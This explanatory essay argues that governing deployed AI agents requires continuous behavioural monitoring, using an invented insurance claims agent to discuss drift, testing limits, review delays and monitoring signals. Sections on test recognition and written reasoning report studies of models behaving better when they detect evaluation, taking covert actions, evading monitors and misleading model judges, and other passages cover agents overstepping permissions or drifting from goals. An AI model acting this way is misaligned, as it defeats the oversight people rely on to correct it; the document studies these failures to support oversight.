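# Continuous Behavioural Monitoring as a Precondition for Governing Deployed AI Agents

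## What it means to monitor a deployed AI agent

Continuous behavioural monitoring means recording and analysing what an AI agent does while it is in use, often enough that somebody can act on a change before it does much harm. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Organisations test agents before deploying them, but an agent's model, instructions, data and users can change afterwards, and its behaviour can change with them. Many researchers, developers and public bodies therefore hold that nobody can govern a deployed agent without watching what it does. Whether they are right depends largely on what they mean by monitoring, a change in behaviour and governing, and writers use all three terms loosely.

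Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle household claims. The agent reads the claim file, queries the customer database to check the policy, drafts a decision, and pays claims up to €200 on its own. Larger claims and all refusals go to a human claims handler, with the draft attached. The agent processes about 400 claims a day.

This insurer is invented, but some real ones are similar. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which has handled food-spoilage claims under AUD 500 in Australia since July 2025. Seven agents handle planning, data security, cover checks, weather checks, fraud detection, payout calculation and case summaries, and a person then makes the payment decision. Allianz automates more of the process in German pet insurance. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically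 in 2025, while staff handled cases in which the system was uncertain. The invented agent combines technology like Nemo's with the pet insurer's degree of automation.

### The agent and its parts

The AI developer Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the tool-based definition above, that there is no agreed definition of an agent. An older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, repeated in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. The tool-based definition is narrower and suits monitoring better because a tool call is a discrete event that a computer can log. It also distinguishes agents from chatbots, since a chatbot that misreads a policy only gives the customer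 a wrong answer, while the claims agent can act on the same mistake by paying out money.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a more detailed list of an agent's parts: a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols that connect them, along with controls on what the agent may do and a system for logging what it did. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space (the range of actions open to it) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). Most of these parts can change after the insurer has approved the agent, as can the data and the people around it.

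| Part | In the claims agent | A possible change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that the insurer rents from a vendor | The vendor retrains or replaces the model |
| Instructions | A standing text with the rules for settling claims | A manager adds a line about settling quickly after storms |
| Tools | File reader, database query, payment function | An engineer adds a tool for sending e-mail |
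| Permissions | Read access to policies, payments up to €200 | The payment ceiling rises to €500 |
| Memory | Notes on earlier claims and customers | Summaries replace the original notes |
| Data | Policy database and claim files | A migration leaves the field for exclusions empty |
| Users | Customers who claim, handlers who review drafts | Customers learn which wording gets a quick payment |

IMDA recommends a formal review for changes of this kind, light for a refined prompt and full for a new model or more autonomy. This works well for the payment ceiling, because someone at the insurer has to raise it. But it works less well when customers learn new wording or a vendor retrains its model without telling anyone, since no one at the insurer has made a decision that could start the review. IMDA also lists anomalous behaviour and degraded performance as triggers, but an organisation will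 notice these only if it is already monitoring the agent.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, treats a system as deployed once it enters "at least partial working operation". A pilot is therefore a deployment. In October 2025, for example, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, released two coding agents to its own employees only, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. Wider access for other agencies was still to come, but the agents were already deployed under this definition. The claims agent is likewise deployed from the first real claim it pays, even if it serves a single region.

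### Monitoring and its neighbours

Rao and colleagues define monitoring just as broadly, as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", and their examples include tracking, evaluation and data collection. A test repeated once a year would therefore qualify. However, they limit monitoring to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes a count of how many insurers use agents.

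Continuous behavioural monitoring is a narrower activity, in which an analyst checks whether an agent's recent traces still look like its baseline. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs during a task. For one insurance claim, the trace might show that the agent opened the file, looked up the policy, found that it covered water damage, and paid €140. The baseline is a record of normal, approved behaviour.

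Testing before release often supplies the first baseline. An insurer, for example, might run its agent on a thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The results apply only to those claims, that model and those instructions, and they are approximate because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

Blocking works on one action at a time. A rule that refuses any payment above €200 will stop a payment of €2,000 but let through a payment of €190 that should have been €120. If such overpayments become more common over the months, the rule won't detect the increase, because it doesn't compare payments over time. In practice, blocking and monitoring overlap. IMDA describes guardrails as both monitoring and constraining behaviour, and a log of refused actions can help identify trends.

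Incident reporting, unlike monitoring, starts only after someone has noticed a harm. An insurer that relied on complaints would learn about wrongly refused claims but miss most overpayments, because customers who receive too much mostly do not complain.

Monitoring is harder to distinguish from auditing. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship as an open question. IMDA treats regular audits as one use of continuous logs, alongside real-time intervention and debugging. A reasonable working distinction is that an auditor examines a past period against set criteria, while a monitoring team follows current behaviour and can intervene in it. Some arrangements fall between the two. At Dayos, whose IT-support agent closes simple tickets by itself, a reviewer reads a cross-section of the agent's records biweekly.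 IMDA calls this an audit, but it happens often enough to serve as monitoring for password resets, which are easy to undo.

Monitoring can therefore be "continuous" without happening at every instant. NIST's glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* explains the word as a frequency sufficient to support risk-based decisions, as does a NIST bulletin (2011). A NIST security control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, adds that different types of control may need different frequencies. These texts concern security measures and organisational risk, but they can naturally be extended to an agent's conduct. The insurer could check every payment as the agent issues it, since money is hard to recover, and read a daily sample of draft letters, which a handler will see anyway.

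Daily review is of limited use if the sample is very small. If a reviewer reads 20 of the day's 400 decisions, and 2% of the 400 contain a new fault, the sample has about a one in three chance of including at least one faulty decision. The insurer may need several days to see the fault, and longer to recognise it as a pattern.

Much of this practice comes from software operations. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 software developers were converging on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole cycle of writing and running software. Operations teams typically watch whether a service is up and how fast it responds. MLOps later extended automated monitoring to machine-learning models, because a service can be up and fast and still produce worse predictions when the data have changed. Much of the know-how is outside academic journals, and most earlier reviews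 left out this industrial material, so *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) draws on blogs and white papers as well as peer-reviewed work. Firms now offer "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" for language models and agents, but Rao and colleagues judge that the inherited tools cover only a small part of what advanced systems need. For example, the claims agent could answer within a second and receive the same mix of claims as last year, yet have begun to skip the policy check before paying, which would show only in the order of its actions.

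### What counts as drift

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in what an agent does compared with its approved baseline, whatever the cause. Temporary changes do not count. The definition covers any cause because people use "drift" for at least four processes. The insurer would respond to each of them differently.

An agent's figures can change because its inputs have changed, which machine-learning engineers call data drift. After a storm, an agent that handles insurance claims may receive hundreds of claims for spoiled food. Its total payments may triple even though it treats each claim exactly as it would have in the spring. If the figures return to normal after the storm season, there was no behavioural drift. If the new mix of claims persists, the agent's overall conduct does differ from the baseline, although the agent itself has not changed, and the right response may be to approve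 a new baseline and leave the agent alone.

An unannounced model change is a change to the model behind a service whose name and version label stay the same. The claims agent might become stricter about receipts overnight, for every customer at once, and nothing in the insurer's own change log would explain it.

An agent can depart from its goal within one long task. Suppose the insurer gives the agent a backlog of 300 storm claims and tells it to pay what each policy covers, but partway through the agent begins to act as though the aim were to clear the backlog. Researchers call this goal drift, but they define it differently. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, defines it as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline, either when the agent faces competing goals or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. *Inherited Goal Drift*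 (2026) defines it as behaviour that diverges from what the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) specifies. An agent that had ignored part of its prompt from the first day would be drifting under the prompt-based definition, even though a comparison with its own earlier behaviour would show no change.

Finally, behaviour can change slowly through memory or altered instructions. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for the weakening of limits as agents store, summarise and delegate them. In one of its examples, an instruction not to delete anything outside a particular folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. Similarly, after several rounds of summarising, the claims agent's note to ask for a receipt above €100 might become a note to ask for receipts where appropriate. Each version looks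 harmless next to the one before. Starting a new session would probably end goal drift, but it would not restore the lost note or a model that the vendor had replaced.

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour over time, so a single unauthorised action is not drift. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term differently, for an agent's first out-of-bounds action within a task, and includes a case only if at least two of eight runs crossed the boundary. That is a useful measure of how prone an agent is to overstep, but not of change over time. Suppose that when the insurer approved the claims agent, the agent opened a file it had no business with once in a thousand claims. If that rate climbs to one in a hundred and stays there, the agent has drifted. At the original rate it has not drifted, but each instance is still a breach that somebody should deal with.

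Other papers define drift differently. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) distinguishes behavioural drift from crashes and hallucinated answers, but looks for it within a single run, tracing back through the agent's steps to find where it began. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" only for strategies that were absent at the start, and adds "semantic" drift away from the intent of a task and "coordination" drift between agents. These categories are better treated as vocabulary than as findings, because they are derived from 342 projected cases rather than from agents in use.

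### Governing an agent, and the claim under test

Governing an agent means setting limits on what it may do, making particular people responsible for it, correcting it when it goes wrong, and being able to suspend or withdraw it. At the insurer, someone sets the €200 ceiling, a named head of claims answers for the agent's decisions, and staff can rewrite its instructions, reverse its payments, halt it for a day or hand its work back to human handlers. Dayos set its agent's limits by scoring every type of IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets alone, proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and never handles the remaining 10%. For correcting and stopping an agent, IMDA recommends scheduling a review for minor alerts, halting the agent until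 a person has looked at serious ones, and terminating it with a fallback in a catastrophe. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI, addresses related matters through the organisation's processes.

The claim that governing an agent depends on monitoring it has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that monitoring is necessary, because an organisation that does not watch its agent cannot set sensible limits, correct the agent or suspend it in time. A counterexample would be an agent that people govern well without watching it, perhaps because its permissions are so narrow that no combination of permitted actions could do serious harm. The strong form is that proper monitoring is enough to govern an agent. This is false when people can see a change but cannot act on it, for example when the insurer's dashboard shows overpayments climbing on a Friday evening and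 nobody has the authority to stop the agent before Monday.

Published positions mostly support the weak form. Rao and colleagues report a growing consensus that monitoring after deployment is "a useful and necessary tool". Anthropic concludes that effective oversight of agents will require new infrastructure for monitoring them in use and new ways for people and agents to manage autonomy together. IMDA wants continuous monitoring to complement testing before release, and places it in one of four areas of governance; the other three are limits on risk, human accountability and the responsibility of users. None of the three treats monitoring as a substitute for the power to restrain an agent.

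## The argument that agents cannot be governed without monitoring

The case for the weak claim, that monitoring is necessary, rests on a short argument whose premises appear across several works:

1. What an agent does in use depends partly on conditions that were absent from its tests.
2. Governing an agent means responding to what it does, by correcting, restricting or suspending it.
3. People can respond only to conduct they know about.
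4. So nobody can govern a deployed agent without monitoring it.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. By visibility they mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They call it a "necessary feature" of frameworks for governing agents and compare it with the ways people keep track of others who act for them, such as an employer's performance reviews or a shareholder's audited accounts. Their term covers more than monitoring, since it includes identifiers that other parties can use to recognise that they are dealing with an agent. They do not recommend immediate adoption of the measures they discuss, and they ask for more work on side effects such as the loss of privacy.

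Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, add that nobody can reliably anticipate many of AI's harms before release, and cite the example of medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps tracking after approval. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to tie monitoring information to specific remedies, as the FDA does when it adds a warning label or withdraws a drug. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that without visibility, policymakers cannot be confident that agents operate safely and in the public interest.

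Two steps in the argument can be disputed. Governing also includes setting limits in advance, which may not require knowing how an agent later behaves. And people can learn how an agent behaves from complaints or a yearly audit, without continuous monitoring.

### What testing leaves open

Real insurance claims arrive as free text, photographs and forwarded e-mails, in combinations that no test set covers in full. Rao and colleagues likewise point out that most AI evaluations take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the varied interactions of real use.

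Outputs also vary when the input stays the same. If the claims agent settles a difficult claim correctly 95% of the time, five test runs on that claim will reveal no fault about 77% of the time.

An agent's actions also build on each other. Suppose the claims agent makes twelve tool calls for each claim and gets each call right 99.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 6% of claims will contain at least one wrong action. In practice, an early error, such as opening the wrong policy, tends to cause later ones. A sequence can also do harm when every step looks fine alone. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which together suggest that somebody is splitting a large sum to stay below a regulatory threshold.

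Parts of an agent can also change after approval. Chan and colleagues focus on deployed agents because users and deployers can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools after testing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that evaluators rely on a separation between training and use. A model does not learn while people are talking to it, so its developer can test each new version before releasing it. Models that learned during deployment would remove that safeguard. The claims agent already weakens it, because its notes on earlier claims influence how it handles later ones even if its model stays fixed. In *AGENTSAFE*, a governance framework from IBM, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) use "static guardrail problem" to describe the habit of assuming that a system certified once will keep behaving well.

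An agent that passes every test can still fail hundreds of times in deployment. Suppose the insurer runs the agent on 1,000 old claims and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so 0.3% is roughly the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates this bound as three divided by the number of clean runs. The agent processes 100,000 claims in 250 days, so the test result is compatible with up to about 300 failures in that time. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the insurer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

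This bound holds only if the runs are independent, the test cases resemble later claims, and whoever marks the results recognises every failure. A bigger test lowers the bound but does not correct a mismatch between old claims and new ones. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring, and the agent would need more than two years to process 300,000 claims. However, every monitored claim is real, so the insurer does not have to guess which cases will matter.

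### Models that recognise a test

The mismatch gets worse if a model can tell a test from real use, because it may then behave better in the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in twelve models in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked each model to identify whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use, using a set of 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of three commercial families did better than its predecessors.

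Li and colleagues asked the question outright, so their result shows what models can recognise, but not whether they consider the question unprompted. Their real transcripts also came from public sources, which may differ from the traffic any one company sees. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activations of each of six models, separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

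A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for governance only if it changes the model's conduct. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that it sometimes does. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert misbehaviour, a model took more covert actions when experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. This is stronger evidence than the recognition rates because the experimenters changed the model's reasoning and its conduct changed as well.

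An agent's instructions may also affect how readily it recognises a test. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) tested agents with different assigned characters on a series of scenarios. The character written as wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested, and once asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". The researchers ran each scenario only once per character, within one continuous conversation, so the result supports little more than measuring recognition separately for each configuration.

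Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score cannot reveal a gap between tested and real behaviour. An agent that acts safely in every test-like situation and never in a real one scores 50% when averaged over equal numbers of the two, and so does an agent that acts safely half the time in both. Extra runs make the 50% more precise but do not distinguish the two agents. The proof is simple, since one number cannot determine two unknowns, but the error in practice can be large. In their worked example, evaluators observe covert scheming in 5% of runs, under a limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, a figure assumed for illustration, the rate in real use is 25%.

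If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A finding that it rarely does so is much less reliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving models the same tasks under test-like and lifelike conditions and comparing the results. This would improve testing without monitoring the deployed agent, so test recognition supports the premise about testing more strongly than the conclusion about monitoring. But evaluators need to know what real use looks like before they can imitate it, and records from deployed agents are the obvious source.

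### What delay costs

If tests cannot settle how an agent will behave, the insurer has to learn about its conduct some other way, and the question becomes how soon. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may take several consequential actions in rapid succession before a human notices. The damage depends on four quantities:

harmful actions = actions per hour × harmful share × (detection delay + response delay)

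Detection delay is the time from the change in behaviour to the alarm, and response delay is the time from the alarm until somebody stops or corrects the agent. The claims agent makes twelve tool calls for each of 400 claims a day, which averages 200 calls an hour around the clock. If 1% of these calls became harmful overnight, the agent would make two harmful calls an hour. Up to 336 could then occur before a weekly review, and up to two before an hourly review.

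These figures are worst cases, in which the fault begins just after a review; the average would be half as large. They are optimistic, though, in assuming that the reviewer recognises the fault at first sight and that the response is immediate. If the fault begins at six on Friday evening and nobody can stop the agent until eight on Monday morning, it lasts 62 hours and causes 124 harmful actions. Hourly reviews over that weekend would prevent no more of these actions than a single review on Monday morning.

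Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) addresses both delays. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The paper uses "real-time failure detection" to mean automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person. Automatic halting nearly eliminates the response delay, but a false alarm will also stop an agent that was working properly.

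### An attempt at a formal proof

Marín and Chaudhary try to argue formally that monitoring is necessary. In their abstract, they describe three properties of a governance system as "individually necessary and collectively sufficient" for addressing documented failure modes. The properties are continuous monitoring, anticipation of violations before they happen, and monotonic restriction, a rule that interventions may tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them.

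They start from a decision rule. A governance system should allow an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

Here S(x) is an estimate of the agent's observed capacity to act correctly, B(x) is an estimated upper bound on the risk that the system cannot observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. B(x) is the sum of three terms: uncertainty from behavioural drift, bias in the treatment of different groups, and a "reality gap" between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence. Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle rather than a theorem, and they only conjecture that the three terms cover the documented failures.

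Marín and Chaudhary's proposition about monitoring is that a system that keeps no record across requests cannot estimate the three terms, and so cannot apply the rule. The proof is that measuring drift requires a window of recent actions, measuring bias requires running counts for each group, and spotting a suspicious sequence requires the history of a session. This is correct, but it follows from their definition of the terms as quantities computed from a history. The proposition does not cover an insurer that governs its agent by another rule, such as approving every payment by hand. The paper describes its results as "internal" to its own framework and does not claim that other systems are unworkable. The proof also does not show that monitoring must be continuous. An analyst could compute all three terms from stored logs once a week, although the system would then be using stale estimates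 to make decisions.

The proposition about anticipation concerns areas such as fund transfers, where a violation has already done harm by the time a system detects it. Marín and Chaudhary conclude that the system must track how fast the risk is growing. In their example, a safety index of 0.6 might be stable, or it might be falling by 0.017 a second and reach zero in about 35 seconds. Their argument is persuasive when safety declines gradually. But behaviour can jump without an earlier trend if a vendor replaces the model overnight. A person who approves transfers beforehand can also prevent harm without a forecast.

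Marín and Chaudhary's forecast of when the index will reach zero can also come too late. The index is a weighted average of three margins, with weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for fairness and 0.2 for stability. If the safety margin is −0.1 and the other two are 0.8, the index is still 0.35, although the agent has already crossed its safety limit. The predicted time can therefore fall after the first real violation. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, but a late warning is more dangerous than an early one. They check each margin separately to catch such cases.

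Monotonic restriction is meant to protect the estimates from attackers. Suppose the system's drift reading is 0.3 and its alarm threshold is 0.4, which leaves a margin of 25%. An attacker who induces the system to raise the threshold to 0.6 makes the margin look like 50%, though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. This is a good reason not to let software relax its own limits under pressure, but it does not show that limits should never loosen. The framework itself needs a human operator to restore limits it has tightened too far.

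Marín and Chaudhary anticipate the charge of tautology and answer it with examples of systems that lack each property. Policy engines that judge every request in isolation, for instance, cannot detect the split transfers. These examples connect the properties to real weaknesses, but they do not show that an agent cannot be governed without those properties. The paper also reports no quantitative empirical evaluation. The necessity claim therefore still depends on the informal premises about testing and delay, and these propositions add little support.

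### Governing without watching

Engineers can limit what an agent can do instead of monitoring what it does. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) raises this objection and replies that constraints assume people can predict failures, while monitoring exists for the failures they cannot predict. This reply overlooks constraints that work whatever the cause of the failure. The €200 ceiling blocks any larger payment, so the insurer need not predict why the agent might overpay. For much the same reason, an agent that can only look up and display train times needs little monitoring.

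The reply does hold for harm that the permissions allow. If the 336 harmful actions of the weekly example were all payments of €200, they would cost the insurer €67,200, and the ceiling would let all of them through. A fixed weekly budget would cap the loss, but genuine customers would go unpaid once the money ran out, and nobody would know which payments had been wrong. Khan and colleagues describe a medical version of the problem, in which an agent leaks identifying details in its summaries of patients' histories. Read-only access would not prevent that. Their framework therefore combines narrow permissions with drift detection and a way to interrupt the agent.

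The case for monitoring is also weaker when an agent's actions can be reversed. If an IT agent resets the wrong password, the user notices within minutes and someone fixes it. But someone has to report a mistake before it can be reversed, and customers who receive too much money seldom report it. Partnership on AI classes financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and these actions account for much of what makes agents useful to businesses.

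Prior approval is better described as a kind of observation, since the approver sees each action before it happens. At 200 actions an hour, one approver would have 18 seconds for each. Khan and colleagues therefore reserve approval for high-impact actions and leave the rest to other safeguards. An approver who sees one transfer at a time might also approve all five of the $4,800 transfers. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents require more than humans in the loop, and treats auditing after the fact, real-time monitoring and steering as the key practices of oversight.

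The law can also govern an agent indirectly, by making the insurer pay for any harm the agent does. Liability gives the insurer a reason to take care even if no regulator monitors the agent. But a customer who sues has to show what the agent did, and Chan and colleagues note that enforcers need some way to identify people who use agents maliciously. Both are difficult without records, and customers who never discover that the agent treated them wrongly will not sue. An insurer that expects to pay damages will probably start monitoring the agent voluntarily, in which case liability mostly determines who does the monitoring.

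These objections reduce the original argument to a narrower claim, that monitoring is necessary when an agent's permitted actions can add up to serious harm that the people affected would not notice or could not undo in time.

### How often is enough

The argument does not require constant monitoring. Partnership on AI says the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. Its later *Agents of Change* summarises the same work as asserting "both the necessity and value" of real-time detection, without mentioning these conditions. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor agents as an open question.

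The delay formula gives a rough answer when turned round:

longest review interval = tolerable harmful actions ÷ (actions per hour × harmful share) − response delay

If the insurer could tolerate ten harmful actions and needed an hour to respond, it would have to review the claims agent every four hours. An agent that summarises meetings, at five actions an hour and with the same harmful share, could go a little over eight days between reviews. The harmful share is unknown before a fault occurs, so the insurer has to plan for a plausible bad case. If it could tolerate only one harmful action from the claims agent, the formula would give a negative interval, meaning that no review after the fact would be fast enough. The insurer would have to block or approve risky actions beforehand.

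Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend matching monitoring to risk, with heavy monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications and much less for one that summarises meeting notes. Cost and privacy are further reasons to monitor low-risk agents less. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that network engineers log as few as one data packet in a thousand. Sampling like this suits faults that recur, because the same fault will turn up in a later sample, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous action.

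Frequent monitoring is useless if nobody acts on it. Stein and Dunlop say that monitoring is no "silver bullet" and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when hospitals combine it with standardised corrective actions. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. If nobody answers an alarm, the response delay is unlimited, however quickly the system raised it. Monitoring that nobody acts on may even do harm, for example if managers raise the claims agent's payment ceiling to €500 because they believe somebody is watching. The weak claim survives this objection, but an insurer that wants to know whether it controls its agent should ask what people did about the last few alarms and how long they took.

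## Signals of drift and how a change is detected

The insurer first has to decide what should set off an alarm. A signal is a measured quantity whose change may indicate drift, such as the share of the agent's payments that claims handlers reverse. Signals don't measure drift directly, so any of them can change for a harmless reason or hold steady while the agent's conduct gets worse. The table lists the main signals, with examples from the claims agent. Tokens, in the row on resources, are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which vendors usually count for billing.

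| Observed | Signal | Change it can reveal | Innocent cause of the same reading | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Choice of tool | The agent looks up the policy in only half of its claims | More follow-up claims on policies it has already checked | The usual tools used on the wrong records |
| Actions | Order of calls | Payments go out before the cover check | An engineer lets two steps run in parallel | A check made at the right time and then ignored |
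| Actions | Parameters of calls | Payments creep upwards, or queries reach other customers' files | Repair prices rise | Wrong values within the usual range |
| Actions | First use of a tool | The agent sends its first e-mail | An engineer added the tool last week | New harm done with familiar tools |
| Actions | Refused permissions | The agent attempts payments above €200 | Somebody misconfigured the permissions | Anything the permissions allow |
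| Outcomes | Success rate | More claims end in a wrong decision | A run of difficult claims | Errors that nobody recognises |
| Outcomes | Reversals | Handlers undo more payments | A stricter handler joins the team | Payments that nobody checks |
| Outcomes | Complaints | More wrongful refusals | A news story tells customers how to complain | Overpayments |
| People | Overrides | Handlers rewrite more drafts | A new company rule is missing from the instructions | Drafts approved unread |
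| People | Interruptions | Staff stop more tasks halfway | New staff are cautious | Tasks that nobody watches |
| People | Approvals without review | Handlers have stopped checking | The drafts have improved | Errors that a careful reader would also overlook |
| Resources | Tokens, time and retries | The agent goes round in circles | Longer documents or a slow server | Quick, cheap mistakes |
| Reasoning | Written reasoning | The agent states a new aim | The vendor changes the style of the text | Aims that the model does not write down |
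| Test tasks | Results on a fixed set of tasks | An unannounced model change | Random variation between runs | Changes in customers, data or memory |

### Actions and outcomes

Actions are a good place to start because the steps leading to a decision on a claim can be counted without knowing the correct decision. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting drift caused by an agent's memory, records "action drift" if any of the following changes: the tool or workflow, the arguments of a call (such as its filters or destination), or the execution, which covers the required calls, their order and the intended output. The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* makes a similar division.

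*DriftGuard* assesses outcomes separately, because a changed plan may do no harm. If the claims agent starts looking up the policy before it opens the claim file, the order of its calls has changed but no customer will notice. Looking up a neighbour's policy is a breach, even though only one argument has changed. Khan and colleagues describe the same fault in a medical agent that shifts from summarising one assigned patient's record to querying the entire database. A count of tool use would show only that the agent makes more queries, so an analyst would have to read the parameters to learn whose records it is querying.

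Refused permission requests are unusually informative because the block prevents the harm while the log still records what the agent attempted. But they cover only the actions the insurer thought to forbid.

Outcomes are closer to what the insurer cares about, but they arrive late. A customer may take three weeks to complain about a refusal, which adds to the detection delay. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, and warn that averages can also hide a local failure. Suppose bicycle thefts make up 2% of claims, and the agent's success rate on them drops from 95% to 45%. Its overall success rate falls by only one percentage point, which looks like normal weekly variation.

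### People and resources

Signals from people depend on their behaviour as well as the agent's. Richard and colleagues observe that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approving its work becomes routine. A 99% approval rate can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the handlers still read the drafts. If a letter takes half a minute to read and the typical approval comes after four seconds, they are probably not reading it. Richard and colleagues recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons for them. Interruptions are also ambiguous, because they can become more frequent as users gain experience, as Anthropic found with its coding agent Claude Code.

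The insurer could also survey users. However, participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Such a survey might still show a change over time, as long as the same sort of person keeps answering.

Resource use is the easiest signal to obtain, because it is already on the vendor's bill. If an agent normally uses 6,000 tokens on a claim and now uses 15,000, something has changed, though the bill doesn't show what. The signal is weakest when an agent starts skipping steps, because the agent becomes faster and cheaper, which a manager may mistake for an improvement.

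### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is attractive to a monitoring team because it may reveal an aim before the agent acts on it. If the claims agent writes that it should clear the backlog by Friday, a reader can spot the goal drift before any wrong payment goes out.

An agent's written reasoning helps only as far as it reflects what drives the agent's actions, and this can vary between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that observers are less able to detect its misconduct by monitoring it. OpenAI bases this largely on adversarial evaluations, in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions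 overall. OpenAI continues to monitor written reasoning, but concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond it.

A drop in worrying passages in an agent's written reasoning is hard to interpret after a model upgrade. If the insurer's vendor replaces the model and the number of such passages halves, the new model may behave better, or it may write down less of what matters. The insurer can tell which only by comparing the agent's actions before and after the upgrade, so written reasoning works better as a supplement to the action log than as a replacement.

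Another model often reads the agent's output because people cannot keep up with the volume, but that model can be misled. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which changing an agent's written reasoning, while keeping its actions the same, raised the false-positive rates of model judges by up to 90%.

### Repeating the same tasks

Most signals reflect both changes in the agent and changes in its work. The insurer can separate the two by giving the agent the same set of old claims every week, with the same starting memory. If the results change, the cause is probably the model, the instructions or the tools, and cannot be the storm season. This is the best available check for an unannounced model change.

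The results will vary a little even if nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues recommend measuring this variation first, by running each task repeatedly with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory fixed. If the claims agent passes 47 of 50 test claims on average, random variation alone has a standard deviation of about 1.7 claims, so a week with 44 passes is unremarkable. They also cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported improvements smaller than the variation between runs.

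A model may recognise these tasks as tests, and the insurer can learn little from them about new kinds of claims or about notes accumulated in the agent's working memory. The insurer therefore also needs signals from real claims.

### From a signal to an alarm

A monitoring team turns a signal into an alarm in five steps:

1. Choose a score that software can compute for every action or every claim. The insurer might record a 1 whenever the agent queries the policy of somebody whom the claim does not name, and a 0 for any other action.
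2. Record a baseline over a period in which people have checked and approved the agent's conduct. Suppose 2% of the claims agent's actions are out-of-scope queries during this period, most of them harmless, such as a look at a spouse's policy.
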